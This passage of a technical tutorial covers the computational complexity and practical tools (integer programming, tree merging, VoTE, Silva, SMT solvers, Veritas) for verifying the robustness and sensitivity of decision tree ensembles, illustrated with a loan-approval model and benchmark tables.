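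Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would break the construction, because setting every variable to 0.5 makes every clause equal 1. Katz and colleagues add a term to prevent this, but as printed it also accepts 0.5. The result still holds because the term is easy to replace. For example, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them, so requiring it to be zero for each variable allows only the values 0 and 1.

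In the general case, then, tree ensembles and ReLU networks are in the same complexity class.

### Sensitivity with one-split trees

The trees in the 3-SAT construction have depth 3, so the problem might still be easy for shallower trees. For sensitivity to a single feature, Ahmad and colleagues had proved NP-hardness with trees of depth 3, but their proof did not cover depths 1 and 2. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved that the problem is NP-hard even with trees of depth 1, which have one split and two leaves.

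The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 9 and the target 8. Each number gets its own yes-or-no feature and a tree that outputs the number for "yes" and 0 for "no". One more feature, s, stands for the attribute that should not matter, such as the applicant's sex. Its tree outputs −8.5 if s is 0 and −7.5 if s is 1. For a target k, these values are −k − 0.5 and −k + 0.5.

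Changing s moves the total by exactly 1. The decision changes only if this step crosses zero, and because all the numbers are whole, that happens only when the chosen numbers add up to exactly k. The table lists every case, with the totals for s = 0 and s = 1:

| Numbers chosen | Sum | Totals with target 8 | Totals with target 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −8.5, −7.5 | −10.5, −9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −5.5, −4.5 | −7.5, −6.5 |
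| 5 | 5 | −3.5, −2.5 | −5.5, −4.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | **−0.5, +0.5** | −2.5, −1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | +0.5, +1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| 3 and 9 | 12 | +3.5, +4.5 | +1.5, +2.5 |
| 5 and 9 | 14 | +5.5, +6.5 | +3.5, +4.5 |
| 3, 5 and 9 | 17 | +8.5, +9.5 | +6.5, +7.5 |

With target 8, changing s alone changes whether an applicant with "yes" for 3 and 5 is approved, so the ensemble is sensitive. With target 10, no row changes sign, so the ensemble is not sensitive. A verifier that could always answer this question quickly could also solve every subset-sum problem quickly. The table doubles in length with each added number, so it would have about 10¹⁵ rows for 50 numbers.

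This proof relies on numbers with many digits. If every leaf value were a multiple of 0.01 between −10 and 10, then 100 one-split trees could produce at most 200,001 different totals. A program could find them quickly by taking the features one at a time and keeping a list of the totals reachable so far. A bank that uses one-split trees could therefore make this check easy by rounding the leaf values before deployment. Rounding doesn't remove the difficulty for deeper trees, since the 3-SAT construction uses only small whole numbers.

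Varshney and colleagues also identify a case that takes polynomial time whatever the leaf values are, provided that each tree has one split and the number of features outside the chosen set has a fixed limit. The program first finds the lowest and highest amounts that the chosen features can contribute. It then tries every combination of intervals for the remaining features and checks whether any brings the total close enough to zero for the chosen features to change its sign. With two remaining features and 50 trees splitting on each, there are 51² = 2,601 combinations to try. Fairness checks usually choose one or two protected features and leave dozens of others, so this case seldom helps a lender.

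### Why the norm matters for one-split trees

Local robustness is much easier to verify than sensitivity for one-split trees under the L-infinity norm. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) group the trees by feature, find the lowest total each group can reach within the permitted change, and add these totals. The sum is exact because all features can take their worst values at the same time. For T trees, the running time grows as T log T, mostly because the thresholds must be sorted.

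Trees 1 and 2 of the loan model are an example, since each has one split. Without Tree 3, our applicant scores 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If income and debt may each change by 5, the worst contributions are +1 and −1. Their total is 0, which is not positive, and an applicant with income 36 and debt 40 gets that score. The method no longer works with Tree 3 included, because that tree tests both features, so the worst leaves may again conflict.

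Sensitivity is harder even with one split per tree because the other features have to bring the total into a narrow range around zero. This requires balancing them against one another rather than only pushing the total as low as possible.

A norm with a shared budget creates a similar difficulty. Suppose an applicant scores 8 and three features, A, B and C, each have one threshold nearby. Changing A by 6 crosses its threshold and lowers the score by 7. Changing either B or C by 5 crosses that feature's threshold and lowers the score by 5.

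- Under L-infinity with a radius of 6, all three features can cross at once, and the score falls to −9.
- Under L0 with two changes allowed, the worst choice is the two largest losses, 7 and 5, and the score falls to −4.
- Under L1 with a radius of 10, the features compete for the budget. A gives the largest loss per unit of change, but choosing it leaves a budget of only 4 and a score of 1. Choosing B and C uses the whole budget and brings the score to −2.

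A program that always chose the change with the largest score reduction per unit of distance would wrongly report this applicant as safe under L1. The task is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Wang and colleagues use this connection to prove that the check is NP-complete for L1, L2 and every other norm between L0 and L-infinity. They also offer a fast alternative that divides the radius into small steps and records the lowest score reachable within each number of steps. It rounds in the attacker's favor, so it is sound but incomplete.

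| Model | Robustness, L-infinity | Robustness, L0 | Robustness, L1 or L2 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | linear | linear | linear | polynomial |
| One-split trees | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Deeper ensembles | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard |

Calzavara and colleagues prove that verifying robustness to L1 and L2 perturbations remains hard even for large-spread ensembles, whose thresholds lie far enough apart that a permitted change to a feature affects at most one tree.

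### Trained models and small regions

Worst-case theory thus supports the common belief only for single trees and some uses of one-split trees. If ordinary ensembles are easier to verify than networks, it must be because of the structure of trained models and the size of the region the verifier searches.

The hardness proofs use models built to encode puzzles rather than models trained on data. Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles from common learning algorithms may be easy to analyze in practice. The same may be true of trained networks. Katz and colleagues verified prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLU units and thus up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity. Their verifier could ignore many of the units, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more.

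The size of the region can matter even more. Suppose a small box around an applicant reaches only one leaf in 90 of the 100 trees and two leaves in each of the other ten. The number of combinations falls from 2⁶⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Similarly, a network has at most 1,024 patterns if all but ten of its units are each certain to stay active or to stay at zero throughout the box, though checking each pattern still requires solving a small optimization problem instead of computing a sum.

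When a requirement covers all possible inputs, a verifier can't start from a small box of inputs. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for every input, but succeeded only with small networks, because they had to compare two copies of the network over the whole input space. For trees, Varshney and colleagues report that their sensitivity tool, SViM, can handle ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8, although the problem is NP-hard even when each tree has a single split.

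## Checking one prediction of an ensemble with integer programming, graph merging or enumeration

Many combinations of leaves can remain even in a small box around one applicant, and the general methods differ in how they search these combinations. The loan applicant with income 36 and debt 38 is a convenient test case because we already know that the ensemble approves the loan as long as neither feature changes by more than 6.

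### Integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is the problem of minimizing a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues translate an ensemble into such a program, and a standard solver then finds the nearest input that gets a different decision.

The translation has one variable for each distinct question in the trees, equal to 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The loan model needs p30 (is income below 30?), p35 (is income below 35?) and q40 (is debt below 40?), which Trees 2 and 3 share. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Below, a, b and c are the leaf variables of Trees 1, 2 and 3, in the order the loan model lists the leaves' outputs, starting with those for low values, and r is the size of the change.

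| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p30 ≤ p35 | An income below 30 is also below 35 |
| a₁ = p30, a₁ + a₂ = 1 | Tree 1 gives −2 below 30 and +1 otherwise |
| b₁ = q40, b₁ + b₂ = 1 | Tree 2 gives +1.5 below 40 and −1 otherwise |
| c₁ + c₂ = p35, c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 1 | Tree 3 gives +1 unless income is below 35 |
| c₁ ≤ q40 ≤ 1 − c₂ | Below 35, Tree 3 gives −2 or +0.5 depending on debt |
| −2a₁ + a₂ + 1.5b₁ − b₂ − 2c₁ + 0.5c₂ + c₃ ≤ 0 | The total leads to a rejection |
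| p35 + 5p30 ≤ r | Income changes by at most r |
| 2(1 − q40) ≤ r | Debt changes by at most r |

The solver minimizes r. The last two rows work because only the thresholds matter. Income has to fall by 1 to reach 35 and by another 5 to reach 30, and debt has to rise by 2 to reach 40. Strictly, income must end just below a threshold, so Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance.

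Other distances need only a different objective. For L1, the solver minimizes p35 + 5p30 + 2(1 − q40), and for L0 it minimizes p35 + (1 − q40). The objective can also weight changes to each feature differently, and linear constraints can be added, such as one that keeps exactly one category active.

Solvers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the answer. The solver first lets the question variables take fractional values. For the loan model, this gives r = 12/7, or about 1.7, with p30 and p35 both equal to 2/7. These fractions don't describe a real applicant, but dropping the whole-number restriction cannot raise the minimum, so the true answer is at least 12/7. The solver then splits on p30. If p30 is 0, the constraints have no solution even with fractions. If p30 is 1, the minimum is 6, and whole-number values achieve it, so the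 certified radius is 6.

Real ensembles can need far more splits. Kantchelian and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi on a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees with depth 4, which can contain 15,000 questions, and found the smallest changes for 100 images of digits. On an ensemble of 1,000 trees with depth 6, which they had retrained on altered images, the solver was still branching after a day on a six-core machine, so they used the closest counterexample it found in an hour. The nearest counterexample can't be farther away than that one but may be closer, so the result can show that a model is fragile but not that it is robust. To certify robustness, a bank would need the solver's lower bound on r, which is also valid whenever the solver stops but may be far too low.

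Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the same program with the open-source solver SCIP on six datasets, including credit, income and fraud data. Verification time rose steeply with both the depth and the number of trees, and using a tenth of the trees cut it by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. Verifying tuned models took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds. They checked only whether a counterexample exists within a fixed radius, which can be much easier than finding the nearest one. The times are useful to a lender, but the certificates are less so, because the experiment encodes categories as consecutive numbers, which treats some categories as closer together than others.

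### Merging trees in a graph

Chen and colleagues turn the check into a graph problem. Each leaf that the permitted inputs can reach becomes a vertex, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. An output configuration is then a set of leaves, one from each tree, with an edge between every pair.

Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point. For intervals on a line, every other interval must extend past the start of the one that starts last in order to overlap it, so they all meet just after that start. A box has one interval per feature, and the same argument applies to each feature separately. This isn't true of shapes in general. For example, three long strips laid out as a triangle overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three.

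Suppose the applicant's income and debt may each change by 5. The sum of the worst reachable leaves is then −2, which, as before, is inconclusive. Merging Trees 2 and 3 means listing their overlapping pairs of leaves and treating each pair as a single leaf:

| Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| +1.5 | +1 | 2.5 |
| −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 |

The worst pair contributes −0.5 and Tree 1 contributes +1, so the total is at least 0.5, which proves that the approval is safe. The merge helped because it removed the impossible combination of −1 and −2. Merging Trees 1 and 2 first would not have helped, because their worst pair sums to 0 and Tree 3 could still subtract 2.

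In a large ensemble, the program merges the trees in small groups, computes the bound, merges the groups, and continues until the bound is good enough. Merging works because the intersection of two overlapping boxes is also a box. The bound at each level is at least as tight as the one before, and it is exact once all the trees are merged. To find a certified radius, Chen and colleagues repeat the check at ten radii, narrowing the range each time.

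The program usually cannot reach the last level. If ten leaves of each tree are reachable and all combinations are possible, a group of eight trees has 10⁸ combinations. With 20 features and two 8-byte limits per feature, their boxes take up 32 gigabytes. Overlap tests remove many combinations in practice, but the program must store all the remaining combinations at one level to build the next, so memory can run out long before the bound is exact. On ensembles of only 20 trees, Chen and colleagues could keep merging until the bound converged to the exact radius. In their main comparison on robustly trained models, no group contained more than nine trees.

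Those few merges are often enough. The table below shows averages per test case for boosted ensembles with ordinary training. Its last column compares the radius certified by merging with the exact radius.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Integer program | Merging | Share of exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 86% |
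| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 47 s | 0.4 s | 66% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 23 s | 0.6 s | 81% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 79% |

On HIGGS, merging was about 3,000 times faster than solving the integer program in full, but it certified a radius a fifth smaller. Stopping the integer program at its first, fractional answer would have been worse than merging, since this took 50 minutes and certified only an eighth of the exact radius. Chen and colleagues also tried a tighter bound that accounts for overlaps between neighboring groups. On HIGGS, it raised the certified share of the exact radius from 79% to 82% but increased the time from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

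An unfinished merge produces no counterexample, because the worst combination it finds may still be impossible. Veritas searches the same combinations in a different order, without finishing each level before starting the next.

### Enumerating regions with VoTE

VoTE avoids the memory problem by examining one combination of leaves at a time. It picks a leaf of the first tree, narrows the input region to the part inside that leaf's box, and moves on to the next tree. If the region becomes empty, VoTE goes back and tries another leaf. After the last tree, it checks the resulting output configuration and discards it. Its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees.

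The original version visited every configuration within the permitted inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested it on a vehicle-collision task with six features, where checking 3,000 test cases on a forest of 25 trees with depth 20 took 42 minutes. After they added noisy copies of the training data, checking a forest of the same size took almost 15 hours, probably because its branches had grown longer. On digit images with 784 features, VoTE listed all the regions for four trees but had not finished for five after 72 hours. With so many features, different trees rarely test the same one, so few combinations of their branches are impossible.

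In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added a quick test that VoTE runs before splitting a region. The test bounds the output over the whole region and returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure". VoTE splits the region only if the result is "unsure".

For the loan applicant and a change of 5, VoTE's initial bounds on the total are −2 and 3.5, so it cannot yet decide whether the prediction is safe. Tree 1 has only one reachable leaf, so processing it leaves the bounds unchanged. Tree 2 splits the region at a debt of 40. Below 40, the total is at least 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5, and at 40 or above it is at least 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. Both parts pass, so VoTE does not need to split on Tree 3.

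On the collision task, the quick test cut the time for a forest of 25 trees with depth 15 from 1,637 seconds to 2. On the digits, when every pixel could change slightly, VoTE finished a forest of 50 trees with depth 10 in about two hours but did not finish forests of 75 trees. In one of the slower experiments, a single image took up 34% of the total time, so you can't reliably tell from an average whether the check for a particular applicant will finish.

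VoTE keeps the search separate from the requirement, so a user can write a new requirement without changing the search. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) used this to check boosted ensembles trained to imitate the 45 aircraft collision networks that Katz and colleagues had verified. Each ensemble had 200 trees of depth 10. They replaced every training example that broke one of ten requirements, and all the ensembles were more than 95% accurate on held-out data. Even so, VoTE found violations of four requirements. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took about ten minutes.

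The permitted inputs can also be a box in which some features are fixed and others are free. In the loan model, where debt never changes the decision, income alone explains the approval. Larger models rarely have such a simple explanation. *Finding minimum-cost explanations for predictions made by tree ensembles* (2023) found that a single prediction can have more than 500,000 minimal explanations, which are sets of features from which none can be dropped.

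### Silva and the cost of memory

Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, took the same idea from program analysis. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Their tool Silva uses boxes as its sets. It computes a range for each class's score over a box of inputs. A class is impossible if its highest score is below another class's lowest.

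If the original class is the only one still possible, the box is safe. If the original class is impossible, every input in the box is a counterexample, and Silva returns the whole box, which is more informative than a single point. Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the procedure is sound and complete as long as the sets can represent the trees' tests exactly, as boxes can when each test involves one feature. The framework allows other kinds of set, but Calzavara and colleagues point out that Silva handles only L-infinity changes.

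Ranzato and Zanella reported that Silva was faster than VoTE on most models, and 6.6 times as fast on the largest boosted ensemble that VoTE finished. However, the two tools ran on separately trained models, and only Silva had a time limit for each image. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later ran both tools on identical models, with 60 seconds per image. In the table, "50 × 10" means 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10.

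| Model | Time, Silva | Time, VoTE | Memory, Silva | Memory, VoTE | Undecided images, Silva | Undecided images, VoTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 25 × 10 | 51 s | 21 s | 4.5 GB | 0.1 GB | 0 | 0 |
| Forest, 50 × 10 | 6,664 s | 4,101 s | 51 GB | 0.1 GB | 33 | 20 |
| Forest, 75 × 5 | 9,710 s | 7,860 s | 51 GB | 0.07 GB | 91 | 84 |
| Boosted, 50 × 10 | 2 s | 2 s | 0.08 GB | 0.1 GB | 0 | 0 |
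| Boosted, 150 × 10 | 7,745 s | 6,795 s | 35 GB | 0.2 GB | 73 | 68 |

Both comparisons come from the developers of one of the tools, but the later one deserves more weight because it used the same models and time limits. The tools differ only modestly in speed, but Silva uses much more memory because it keeps a growing collection of boxes, whereas VoTE follows one path at a time. VoTE's low memory use also makes it easy to check many images in parallel, and using 32 processor cores made the slowest of these runs 26.5 times faster. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023), Silva left 168 digit images undecided even with 100 gigabytes of memory.

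### What size does not predict

VoTE took 2 seconds to check the boosted ensemble of 50 trees in the table. In the earlier experiments, it took 23,292 seconds, or about six and a half hours, to check another boosted ensemble with the same number and depth of trees, the same task and almost the same accuracy. Faster hardware cannot explain a gap that large. The ensemble that took hours to check was robust on 16% of the images, and the one that took 2 seconds was robust on 94%. A likely explanation for the gap is that the more robust ensemble's scores were usually far from a tie, so rough bounds were enough to decide most images immediately.

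The type of ensemble doesn't reliably predict verification time either. Gerlach and colleagues found boosted trees about ten times faster to verify than ordinary random forests, although the tuned models also differed in size. Ranzato and Zanella found the opposite on sensor data from electric motors. A bank that wants to know whether verification is practical should time it on a sample of its own applicants, using the model it intends to deploy.

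### Logic solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers look for values that make a logical formula true. The formula can combine "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Tree 1 becomes "income is below 30 and t₁ = −2, or income is at least 30 and t₁ = 1", and the other trees follow the same pattern. The formula also requires that the input stay within the permitted changes and that t₁ + t₂ + t₃ ≤ 0. If no values satisfy the formula, the approval is safe.

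This encoding is easy to write and suits requirements with many logical conditions. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe two tools that speed it up by running solvers in parallel. VeriGB, by Gil Einziger and colleagues, looks for different counterexamples at the same time, and a tool from the Leuven group divides the input space into regions.

### Choosing a method

All of these methods are sound in exact arithmetic, and complete if they finish. With a time limit, the choice between them depends on how useful their results are when they stop early.

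| Method | Result when time runs out | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Best counterexample so far, if any, and a lower bound on the distance | The nearest counterexample under various norms, prices and linear conditions |
| Merging | A certified radius that may be too small | Certifying many rows quickly when the permitted changes form a box |
| VoTE | Undecided | Custom requirements and machines with little memory |
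| Silva | Undecided | Finding whole regions of counterexamples under L-infinity |
| SMT solver | Unknown | Requirements with complicated logic |

A bank could first merge small groups of trees for every applicant, which would certify the easy cases in seconds, and then run VoTE on the rest. The integer program is worth its longer running time when the bank needs the actual distance to the nearest rejection, or when the permitted changes share a single overall limit. The report should count applicants who are still undecided separately. Ranzato and Zanella account for undecided cases by giving robustness as a range, such as 19.8% plus or minus 0.4 points, instead of counting them as safe.

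## Checking one prediction of an ensemble with Veritas

Veritas also searches combinations of leaves, but it computes a bound for each partial combination and always extends the one whose bound comes closest to breaking the requirement. If it runs out of time, it still returns bounds on the answer. Veritas is available for Windows, macOS and Linux from PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

### A requirement as an optimization problem

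To check an approval, Veritas looks for the lowest total that the permitted changes allow:

minimize T(x), where x is any permitted version of the applicant.

If the lowest total is positive, no permitted change leads to a rejection. If it is zero or negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. To check a rejection, Veritas maximizes the total instead.

In their 2021 proceedings paper on Veritas, Devos and colleagues state the problem as maximizing T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁), the difference between two models' outputs, over inputs that satisfy a given condition. Replacing one model with a constant 0 gives the check of a single prediction. The general form covers questions about pairs, such as how much an insurer's health scores can differ for two middle-aged women who differ in only one attribute.

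### Boxes, resolved trees and the score

Veritas searches through states, each with a box of inputs. The first state's box contains all the permitted changes. A tree is resolved in a state if every input in the box reaches the same leaf of that tree, and unresolved otherwise. When every tree is resolved, all inputs in the box get the same total, and the state is called an output configuration.

Each state s also has a score, f(s) = g(s) + h(s). When Veritas minimizes the total, the two parts are:

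- g(s), the sum of the outputs of the resolved trees, plus any constant that the model adds to every prediction.
- h(s), the sum of the lowest reachable leaf in each unresolved tree.

The second part ignores conflicts between trees, so it may combine leaves that no applicant can reach together. The true total can therefore be higher than f(s) but never lower.

To expand a state, Veritas picks an unresolved tree and creates one new state for each leaf that is still reachable. Each new state's box is the part of the old box that lies inside the leaf's box. This resolves the chosen tree and often others too, because a smaller box reaches fewer leaves.

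Suppose our applicant's income of 36 and debt of 38 may each change by up to 3. Tree 1 is resolved from the start, because every income from 33 to 39 gives +1. Trees 2 and 3 are not. Their lowest reachable leaves are −1 and −2, which brings the first score to −2. This is inconclusive, so Veritas splits on Tree 2:

| State | Income | Debt | g | h | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33 to 39 | 35 to 41 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
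| Tree 2 gives +1.5 | 33 to 39 | 35 to below 40 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Tree 2 gives −1 | 33 to 39 | 40 to 41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two new boxes together contain every permitted applicant, and the total is at least 0.5 in both, so the approval is safe even though Tree 3 is still unresolved.

### Why the search finds the optimum

With only two new states, the order of the search made no difference. It matters more if each feature may change by up to 7, which allows incomes from 29 to 43 and debts from 31 to 45. No tree is resolved at first, and the score is −2 − 1 − 2 = −5. Splitting on Tree 1 gives one state with incomes below 30 and a score of −5, and another with incomes of 30 or more and a score of −2.

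Veritas expands the state with the lowest score, so it continues with the incomes below 30. Splitting this state on Tree 2 also resolves Tree 3. For debts below 40, the total is −2 + 1.5 − 2 = −2.5, and for debts of 40 or more it is −2 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5. The lowest score among the open states is now −2.5, and it belongs to a state in which every tree is resolved. Any applicant in that state's box, such as one with an income of 29 and a debt of 38, is a counterexample.

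The search can stop without splitting the incomes of 30 or more, because no total in that state can be lower than its score of −2, which is higher than −2.5. For any ensemble, when a fully resolved state has the lowest score of all open states, its total is the minimum, because every other open state has a bound at least as high.

This method is a version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Its guarantee depends on h never overestimating the lowest total still possible. If h could be too high, the search might place the state with the true minimum too far down the list and stop before reaching it. The score also never falls when Veritas splits a state, since a smaller box cannot make new leaves reachable.

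In the worst case, Veritas may have to examine as many combinations as merging does. The bounds help only if they rule out most combinations early. They also take time to compute, because Veritas must compare each new state's box with the leaves of all the remaining trees.

### Limits on the answer before the search ends

A* can take a long time to produce its first complete combination. For example, the search over a large ensemble might have one state near the start, with g = −2 and h = −50, and another with most trees resolved, with g = −35 and h = −12. Their scores are −52 and −47, so Veritas goes back to the early state, even though its bound is low mainly because so many trees are unresolved.

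To reach complete combinations sooner, Devos and colleagues give h less weight:

f(s) = g(s) + ε × h(s), with ε between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, the scores become −27 and −41, and the search continues with the nearly complete state. The first combination it completes may not have the lowest total, but its total is an output the model can actually produce. Veritas then raises ε step by step, reusing the list of open states instead of starting again.

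The search thus produces anytime bounds, which hold even if it stops early. The lower bound on the minimum is the lowest unweighted score among the open states, and the upper bound is the lowest total found so far. As the search runs, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls until they meet.

The weighted search also limits how far its solution can be from the optimum. For example, if a maximization with ε = 0.8 finds a solution with a total of 4, the maximum is at most 4/0.8 = 5. This bound requires leaf values that are zero or positive, but a user can add a constant to a tree's leaves to meet this condition and subtract it from the final total. In practice, the unweighted search usually gives better bounds, and Devos and colleagues use the weighted version mainly to get solutions quickly.

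In a 2024 paper, Devos and colleagues describe another way to relax the search. Veritas collects all the states whose scores are within a fixed distance of the best score, and uses a second rule to choose which of them to expand, such as picking the state with the most resolved trees. The resulting solution is at most that distance from the optimum.

### Reading a proof, a counterexample or a timeout

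For an approval, a lower limit above zero proves that the model approves every input in the box the bank specified, even if the search has not found the exact minimum. The proof does not cover inputs outside that box.

Veritas looks for the lowest total within the permitted changes, so its counterexample tends to be the clearest rejection and is usually not the one nearest the original input. The integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues returns the nearest one. Cascioli and colleagues show the difference on handwritten digits, where the integer program's altered images look more like the originals than Veritas's do.

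If time runs out with limits of −1.2 and 0.8, the lowest total is somewhere between them. The worst applicant that Veritas has found is still approved with a score of 0.8, but a rejection remains possible, so the bank has to count this approval as undecided. The limits can still help the bank decide whether to run Veritas for longer, because a lower limit of −0.1 is more likely to rise above zero in a few more minutes than one of −20.

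As with merging, the bank can find a certified radius by repeating the check at about ten radii. If a check is undecided, the bank must assume a counterexample may exist and try a smaller radius. The certified radius may therefore be smaller than the true one, but never larger.

### Extra conditions

To enforce conditions such as "exactly one employment status", Devos and colleagues use a function that accepts a state only if some input in its box satisfies the condition. If the box requires both the "employed" column and the "self-employed" column to be 1, Veritas discards the state and creates no further states from it. This is safe because splitting a box cannot add valid inputs.

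A limit on the total change could work the same way. The smallest total change needed to reach a state's box never decreases as the box shrinks, so Veritas could discard a state once that change exceeds the limit.

### Experiments from 2020 and 2021

The proceedings paper compares Veritas with merging and an exact integer program on boosted ensembles for seven datasets. Devos and colleagues used the same numbers and depths of trees as Chen and colleagues used for merging. The table gives the average time per test case and the average certified radius as a share of the exact radius.

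| Dataset | Integer program, time | Merging, time | Merging, share | Veritas, time | Veritas, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 37 s | 2.9 s | 56.9% | 0.5 s | 99.2% |
| Fashion images | 85 s | 0.3 s | 86.8% | 6.5 s | 90.8% |
| HIGGS | 2,640 s | 2.9 s | 46.3% | 1.5 s | 88.1% |
| IJCNN1 | 9.3 s | 2.8 s | 90.0% | 0.3 s | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 30 s | 4.3 s | 83.5% | 2.2 s | 85.5% |
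| Web spam | 36 s | 1.2 s | 68.5% | 1.3 s | 94.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.7 s | 0.07 s | 91.7% | 1.6 s | 95.1% |

Veritas certified a larger average radius than merging on every dataset and was faster on four of the seven. The gain ranges from 2 percentage points on the ten digits to 42 on forest cover and on HIGGS. Merging did worse on HIGGS here than in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, where it certified 79% of the exact radius, but the two groups trained separate models. On the digits 2 and 6, the integer program gave exact answers in less than half the time Veritas needed for approximate ones. Devos and colleagues could not explain why the integer program did so well on an ensemble of 1,000 trees.

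Veritas is also easier to stop at a chosen time than merging, whose running time jumps from one setting to the next. On ten forest-cover examples, merging took 0.43 seconds on average at one setting and 11 seconds at the next. At the setting after that, it reached its 8-gigabyte memory limit without a result. Veritas never used more than 150 megabytes in the seven-dataset comparison, but its list of open states can keep growing in a long search, whereas VoTE keeps only a single path.

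The integer-programming solver took 114 hours across all its runs. Stopping each run once its upper and lower bounds on the radius were within 20% of each other would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas took 2.7 hours in total, and its answer was within 20% of the exact radius in 82% of cases.

The 2020 preprint contains three other comparisons with merging, which the proceedings paper leaves out. The first measured robustness on handwritten digits, using a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 5 and one classifier per digit. Devos and colleagues chose 1,260 pairs of an image and a target digit and checked ten radii for each, with limits of 10 seconds and 4 gigabytes per check. Veritas gave a tighter bound in all 12,600 checks, and in 59% of them it matched merging's best bound more than 1,000 times faster. Yet the tighter bounds increased the certified radius for only 15.5% of the pairs,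 because merging had already reached the same radius for the rest.

The stress test was to find the highest total an ensemble can produce for any input. The ensembles had 50 to 400 trees of various depths, and each run could take up to two minutes. Veritas gave tighter bounds on this total than merging on all four datasets, including for the largest models.

The remaining experiment used random constraints on the features, with 2,160 problems for each of the same four datasets. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8, with 30 seconds allowed per problem. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as merging did. On three of the datasets, the distance between its limits was at most half of the upper limit in more than 95% of cases, compared with 3% to 11% for merging. On HIGGS, the figure for Veritas was 69%. Limits that far apart can still settle a loan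 decision if both are on the same side of zero, but not if zero lies between them.

Devos and colleagues left Silva and VoTE out of these experiments because those tools check a fixed radius and do not estimate the distance to the nearest counterexample. The results therefore support choosing Veritas over merging when the size of the radius matters, but they don't show which tool is fastest for a yes-or-no check.

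### Models with more than two classes

A lender may approve an application, refer it to a loan officer, or reject it. The simplest requirement is that the decision stays the same. The lender can check this by comparing the original decision's score with that of each alternative in turn, because the decision changes only if an alternative scores higher.

To find out whether a change can lead to one particular decision, such as turning a rejection into an approval, the lender has to compare that decision with all the others at once. The model predicts "approve" only if it scores higher than both "refer" and "reject" for the same input. Checking each pair separately is not enough, because the checks can find one input where "approve" scores higher than "refer" and another where it scores higher than "reject", even if no input meets both conditions.

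Devos and colleagues prove this with a random forest of three trees and three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each leaf holds one number per class, and the forest predicts the class with the highest sum across the trees.

- Tree 1 gives (5, 2, 4) if age is below 40, and (5, 18, 12) otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives (2, 3, 13) if height is below 200. From 200 upward, it gives (3, 17, 3) if age is below 50 and (5, 0, 0) otherwise.
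- Tree 3 gives (8, 1, 1) if body mass index (BMI) is below 28. From 28 upward, it gives (1, 2, 13) if height is below 200 and (1, 17, 2) otherwise.

Suppose the target is class 0. The pairwise checks can return these two people:

| Person | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 32, height 175, BMI 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 | Class 2 |
| Age 32, height 201, BMI 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 | Class 1 |

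Class 0 beats class 1 for the shorter person and class 2 for the taller one, so both checks succeed. But class 0 beats class 1 only at heights below 200, and it beats class 2 only at heights of 200 or more, so the forest never predicts class 0.

If we change the 18 in Tree 1 to 16 and both 17s to 15, the pairwise checks can still return the same two people, neither of whom gets class 0. But the changed forest predicts class 0 for a 51-year-old with a height of 204 and a BMI of 20, whose sums are 18, 17 and 13. Two successful pairwise checks therefore don't show whether anyone gets class 0.

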